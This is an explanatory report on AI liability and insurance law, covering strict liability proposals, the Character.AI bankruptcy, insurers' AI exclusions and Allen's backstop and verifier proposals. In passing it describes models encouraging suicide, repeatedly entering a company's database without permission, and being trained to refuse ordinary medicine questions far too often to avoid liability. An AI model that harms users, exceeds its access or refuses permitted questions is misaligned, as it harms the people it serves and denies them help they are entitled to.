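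The draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, it could stop states from adopting the Institute's bill. The draft's prospects looked poor even in September. President Trump said the government already had enough power and hinted that he would not sign new AI rules, according to *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which drew on Reuters' coverage.

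At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued for a simpler principle, "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The published summaries of his bill mention no minimum loss, so it might well cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which would be too small for the Institute's bill. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

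Sam Altman distinguishes "bad things" that people should accept from catastrophic risks. This distinction helps people decide which risks to take, but somebody still has to pay when an accepted risk causes harm.

### What courts would accept

Ryan Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, but Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, thinks an existing doctrine fits. American courts impose strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even if everyone is careful. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI poses this kind of risk to computer systems. Under strict liability, juries would not have to work out from cutting-edge research what a careful developer would have done.

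He admits that the case would not be easy to win. Courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical injury and property damage, but the florist lost data and sales. A legislature could extend the doctrine, and the Institute's bill would partly do so by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

Ramakrishnan proposes a smaller change that judges could make themselves. Judges would keep the negligence standard but let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide or doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The victim would not need an expert witness for the jury to make that inference. Such witnesses may be hard to find because many independent specialists used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to models.

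He would also let victims recover some purely financial losses. In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. Hugging Face was in much the same position.

### Whether developers would stop looking for risks

A developer that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that may help a victim show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew. That can lead to punitive damages, an extra payment meant to punish. Ramakrishnan considers this the most troubling effect of liability, because the public relies on developers to discover what their models can do.

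Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. A developer that has to pay whether or not it knew about a flaw can't use ignorance as a defense, but it may still save money by not looking if few victims can prove their claims. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a one in five chance of having a flaw that would cause $200 million in losses. Looking for the flaw costs $2 million and removing it costs $20 million, so a developer that looks expects to spend $6 million. A developer that doesn't look expects to pay $40 million if every victim can prove its claim, but only $4 million if one in ten can prove that the model was to blame. Looking is cheaper only when more than 15% of the losses lead to successful claims.

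The example suggests that making harm easier to trace matters as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability. Courts could help by presuming that the model caused the harm if the developer has not kept proper records. Ramakrishnan does not think any change to liability law would be enough on its own. He proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate risks properly.

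Lawsuits can also make information public. A claimant who has to prove carelessness will search for what the company knew. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model before Google's. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. Without the lawsuit, the public might not have heard either account in detail. Strict liability would give claimants less reason to search, although the prospect of punitive damages would still give them some.

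### Open-weight models

Ramakrishnan points out that liability can favor open-weight release, the riskier kind, because victims can seldom show which open model a criminal used. Negligence offsets this somewhat, since a jury might decide that publishing the weights was careless. Strict liability provides no such check, because the developer owes the same amount whether or not publishing them was reasonable.

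The Institute's bill tries to close this gap by making developers liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of an open-weight release, including one caused by a model that somebody else derived from the original, though victims would still have to identify the model that caused the harm.

Such a rule could stop some releases. Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 200 chance that its model will contribute to a 10-billion-dollar disaster within five years. Its expected bill is 50 million dollars. A company that sells access can add that to its prices, but one that gives the model away has to find the money elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, lists less open-source development among the idea's main drawbacks. That would be a loss because outside researchers study models whose files they can examine, and defenders such as Hugging Face's staff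 have relied on them.

Supporters of the rule can reply that if the developer avoids a 50-million-dollar expected loss, other people still bear it. If the release brings the public benefits worth more than that in research, privacy and competition, a government could subsidise the release. But a rule that bound only American developers might achieve little, since criminals could download a foreign model instead. The AI LEAD Act has a part on registering foreign suppliers of AI systems, which might make them easier to sue, though a court would still have to collect the money.

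### Benefits that users would lose

Charging a developer for all the harm can make a worthwhile release unprofitable, as in the earlier release-date example. Ramakrishnan thinks the effect on a model's everyday answers may matter more. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody used its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse such questions far too often. He notes that liability has probably driven some useful products, such as vaccines, off the market or reduced their supply.

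Those who agree with Weil can answer that a subsidy could reward developers for the benefits while liability charged them for the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could calculate such a subsidy for a technology with so many uses. A general grant also wouldn't change how the model answers the question about medicine, because the developer would still save money each time the model refused.

Limiting strict liability to catastrophes avoids much of this, but the Institute's bill would bring some of it back by adding up separate deaths over 12 months. A popular model talks to many vulnerable people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) applies OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania to 900 million users, which gives 630,000 people a week. Suppose that a model's health advice saved 1,000 lives in a year and cost 100. The developer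 would have to pay for the 100 deaths and would receive nothing for the 1,000 lives saved. If it stopped the model from answering health questions, 900 more people would die. Counting only single events, as California does, would remove this problem, but it would also excuse a developer whose model killed people one at a time.

### Dividing the bill

Hilbert, a computational social scientist at the University of California, Davis, would divide liability by the decisions each party made. The developer chooses the model's training objectives and data, the deployer chooses its instructions, limits and audience, and the user chooses the request. Courts would trace the harm to those choices and ask how specific and foreseeable each one was.

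Dividing liability suits harms that both sides have to prevent, but it is harder to apply than a rule that names one payer. Hilbert himself lists how to divide shares among many contributors as an unsolved problem. Lior told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

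A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes would also want to refuse risky customers, dictate how the others use the model, or replace them. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. If the developer ran the shops' assistants itself, it could require proof of identity everywhere and spare 1,000 shops the cost of a filter. But the software firms that now build such assistants would lose their business, and the shops would depend even more on one supplier.

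## Can anyone pay for or insure a large loss?

Liability influences a company through the money it expects to lose, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a loss exceeds that amount, a court can still order the company to pay in full, but the victims will not get the excess.

### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a small developer has $500 million in assets, and its new model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster in the next year. The expected loss to society is $100 million. The disaster would bankrupt the developer, but it would lose only its $500 million, so its own expected loss is $5 million. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $50 million but the developer's by only $2.5 million. If the disaster happened, the victims would receive 5 cents for every dollar they had lost.

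Strict liability does no better than negligence here, because under either rule a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. Shareholders lose their investment but don't have to cover the rest of the loss. A real developer might still buy the safeguard because its managers care about their jobs and reputations, but the threat of lawsuits would have little effect on that decision.

The largest developers can pay much more. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is using its own resources to help fund it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source put the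 figure significantly lower. A settlement as large as Anthropic's would be five times that amount. The disasters that OpenAI's safety framework classifies as severe start at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the company had raised.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A captive sets money aside for claims, but most of that money is still the developer's own.

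### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app in the *Garcia* case, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

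Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial problems. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and it had spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had $50 million to $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debts, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

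In early December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app with a bid of over $32 million. Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid is cash, according to The News International (2026). The two sales would raise about $45 million in cash, which is less than Character.AI's debts. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and state regulators are objecting.

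The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, families with unsettled lawsuits generally could not pursue the buyers. They and the other creditors would have to claim a share of whatever the company has left. Bankruptcy costs and any lenders with collateral are usually paid first. If $20 million remained for ordinary creditors who were owed $80 million, a family with a valid $1 million claim would receive $250,000.

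Character.AI had agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's, earlier in the year. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain what will happen to the remaining lawsuits. Families who also have a claim against a richer company are better placed to recover money, as Garcia was when she sued Google.

### What insurance could do

Insurance could solve both problems in the invented example. An insurer that covered the developer for the full $10 billion would pay the victims, but it would have to charge more than $100 million a year. If the insurer could see that the safeguard halved the risk, it could cut that price by about $50 million, and the developer would then spend $20 million on the safeguard.

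Insurers have improved safety in this way before. In 1896, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts American fire codes. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

But the developer would not choose to buy this policy, because it would pay over $100 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

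Insurance also adds its own costs, such as staff, lawyers and profit. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that expanding strict liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating injured people through insurance. Customers would pay much of that cost through higher prices.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Most standard business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover AI losses without the insurer having charged for them. Sharkey and Abraham call this "silent" cover in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS cites a July report, written partly by insurers, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

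Insurers have begun asking American state regulators to let them exclude AI losses from business policies. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. More than 60 insurers have applied this year, most using standard wording that became available in January.

One of the broadest exclusions, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the shop's policy had this exclusion and the customer with the burned arm mentioned the assistant in her lawsuit, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the cooker itself later turned out to be faulty.

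Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once regulators approve it, however. AIG, another large insurer, has secured permission but says it has no current plans to use it. The 80% figure therefore reflects how willing regulators are to let insurers withdraw, not how many businesses have already lost cover. Ordinary liability policies still covered bodily injury and damage to physical property from AI defects, according to an October 2025 analysis by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. But of the 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type in the analysis, 90 were excluded.

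Silent cover can be a problem for customers too, because a business may not find out whether its policy covers AI until after an accident. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

### Why AI losses are hard to insure

An insurer sets its price by estimating how often losses happen and how large they are, and it has little evidence about either for AI. The same kind of failure, an AI system presenting false information as fact, cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

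Insurers also can't see how their customers use AI. A shop with insurance may stop reading its assistant's logs because the insurer will pay for a leak. Shops that know their assistants are badly set up are the most eager to buy insurance. If the insurer charges everyone the same price, careful shops may decide the policy isn't worth it, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers and forces it to raise the price.

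Some safeguards make large losses harder to insure. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to protect the public, but this also kept insurers from examining what the model could do. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Losses that happen at the same time are the hardest to cover. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, about 100 shops will claim each year, and the bill will usually fall between $8 million and $12 million. Suppose instead that all the shops use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The average bill is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

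The insurer must have that billion dollars available. If investors want a 5% return for providing it, that costs $50 million a year, and the price per shop rises from about $1,000 to about $6,000 before any other expenses. Many shops would go without insurance. Insurers can normally pass part of a large risk to other insurers around the world, but this helps less if those insurers' customers use the same model.

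### What specialist policies cover

A few companies now sell insurance written specifically for AI.

| Provider | What it covers | Who can buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that falls below an agreed level of accuracy | Companies whose system the insurer can assess |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | Companies that want separate AI cover |
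| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses involving AI agents | Companies that meet AIUC's safety standard, which outside evaluators check every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies that use it |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act | Companies that develop or run their own models |

Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC covers up to $50 million, the highest limit CSIS found. Either limit would easily cover the shop's earlier loss, including the $66,000 its contract left it to bear. But the shop would have trouble qualifying for coverage. AXA XL's policy, for example, excludes businesses that use somebody else's service, such as ChatGPT. For a developer, even $50 million is too little. It would have covered one thirtieth of Anthropic's settlement.

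Sharkey and Abraham think worries about insurability are exaggerated. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, also began with small policies and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They expect AI insurance to grow in the same way.

### What happened with cyber insurance

A large insurance market can pay for losses without preventing many of them. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would reward companies for better security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the market grew but insurers mostly did not offer those rewards.

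Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Because insurers could not measure security well, most set prices by a company's revenue and industry. Two shops with the same sales would pay the same price even if only one had paid for protection. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. The surge surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' prices.

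Insurers had reasons to avoid learning more about cyberattacks. The lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes did not want a record of which protections had been missing, because victims might use it in court (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, except for harms that are visible and frequent, such as crashes of self-driving cars, where insurers can collect enough data to set sensible prices. For most other AI risks, the two scholars want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests directly.

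According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard, so their record is not entirely bad.

In a CSIS report, Gregory Allen largely accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's account and argues from it that AI insurance should have, from the start, the tools that cyber insurance lacked. Cyber insurers never shared enough data, agreed on standards that an auditor could check, or found a reliable way to look inside their customers' systems.

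His answer doesn't resolve their objection that cyber insurers also kept checks light because customers disliked intrusive ones and could go to a competitor. Better tools won't help if the insurer that uses them loses business. AIUC's quarterly checks suggest that some customers will accept scrutiny in return for cover, but AIUC is one small company, and its customers may already have been unusually careful.

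### Four proposals

Allen makes four proposals, and the non-profit Fathom, which developed the idea behind the last of them, paid for his report.

#### Collecting data on losses

The first is a national database of AI incidents, run by the standards agency NIST. It would copy an aviation scheme that NASA has run since 1976, in which pilots report near misses. Staff remove the names, and reporting gives pilots some protection from punishment, so they send in tens of thousands of reports a year. AI companies would report routine incidents voluntarily on similar terms, while a new law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

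Schwarcz and Wolff also want more data, though they doubt that companies will volunteer it. Victims are more likely to object, because Allen suggests that the law could keep submitted reports out of court cases. That would encourage companies to be frank but could deny the florist the evidence it needs. A narrower rule might protect the report but still let the florist demand the logs behind it.

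#### Reviewing the exclusions

Allen also wants state regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and to make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London required such declarations for cyber losses from 2019. Some businesses would learn that they had no cover, but they could then look for it before an accident.

#### A public backstop

For the largest losses, Allen points to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, passed when private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants on their own. Each plant's operator carries insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, and the federal government backs both. The July report outlines an AI version with roughly $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

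Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets and no insurance causes a $30 billion loss. With a backstop, ten developers of equal size would pay into a $20 billion fund.

| Who bears the loss (billions of dollars) | Without a backstop | With a backstop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 5 | 2 |
| Its insurer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nine other developers | 0 | 18 |
| The federal government | 0 | 9.5 |
| The victims | 25 | 0 |

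The victims do far better, but the developer that caused the loss pays less than before, unless the government can reclaim money from it. Paying less weakens its reason to be careful. The other nine developers would each owe $2 billion for someone else's mistake, so they would have a strong reason to press it for better safeguards. They might also use that pressure to keep out new rivals.

The nuclear comparison is limited because an accident at one of the roughly one hundred commercial reactors in the United States, all in known places, is easy to identify. A faulty model could cause thousands of scattered losses, and people would argue about whether they belonged to the same event. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. Allen therefore proposes that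 Congress define a qualifying AI disaster in advance and wait for better data before starting the scheme.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The small developer in the first example could then no longer ignore most of the damage it might do. But the right amount would be hard to set. If the law required $10 billion of cover and insurers offered only a few hundred million, no developer could comply. Letting companies set aside their own money instead would favour the richest. A requirement of $500 million might be achievable, but it would leave 95% of a $10 billion disaster uncovered.

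#### Licensed verifiers

Allen's last proposal would give insurers information they cannot currently see. Governments would license independent organisations, or verifiers, to check AI systems against agreed standards, and insurers could use the results to set prices. In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a voluntary trial with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. Courts there will give a passed check some weight as evidence. A draft bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months.

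Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold risky investments shopped around for a rating agency that would approve the investments. Allen replies that verifiers would need a licence, and that the Connecticut law and an Ohio bill forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules deal with one conflict of interest, but a verifier that fails too many customers could still lose business to a more lenient one. An insurer that chose the verifier would have less reason to accept a lenient one, because it would have to pay for the verifier's mistakes.

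Under the Ohio bill, a company that passed the check would be presumed not liable for the harms the check covered. To overcome that presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had intentionally done wrong, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. If the shop's assistant had passed, the customer with the burned arm would probably get nothing for an ordinary careless mistake, and the shop would have less reason to buy insurance.
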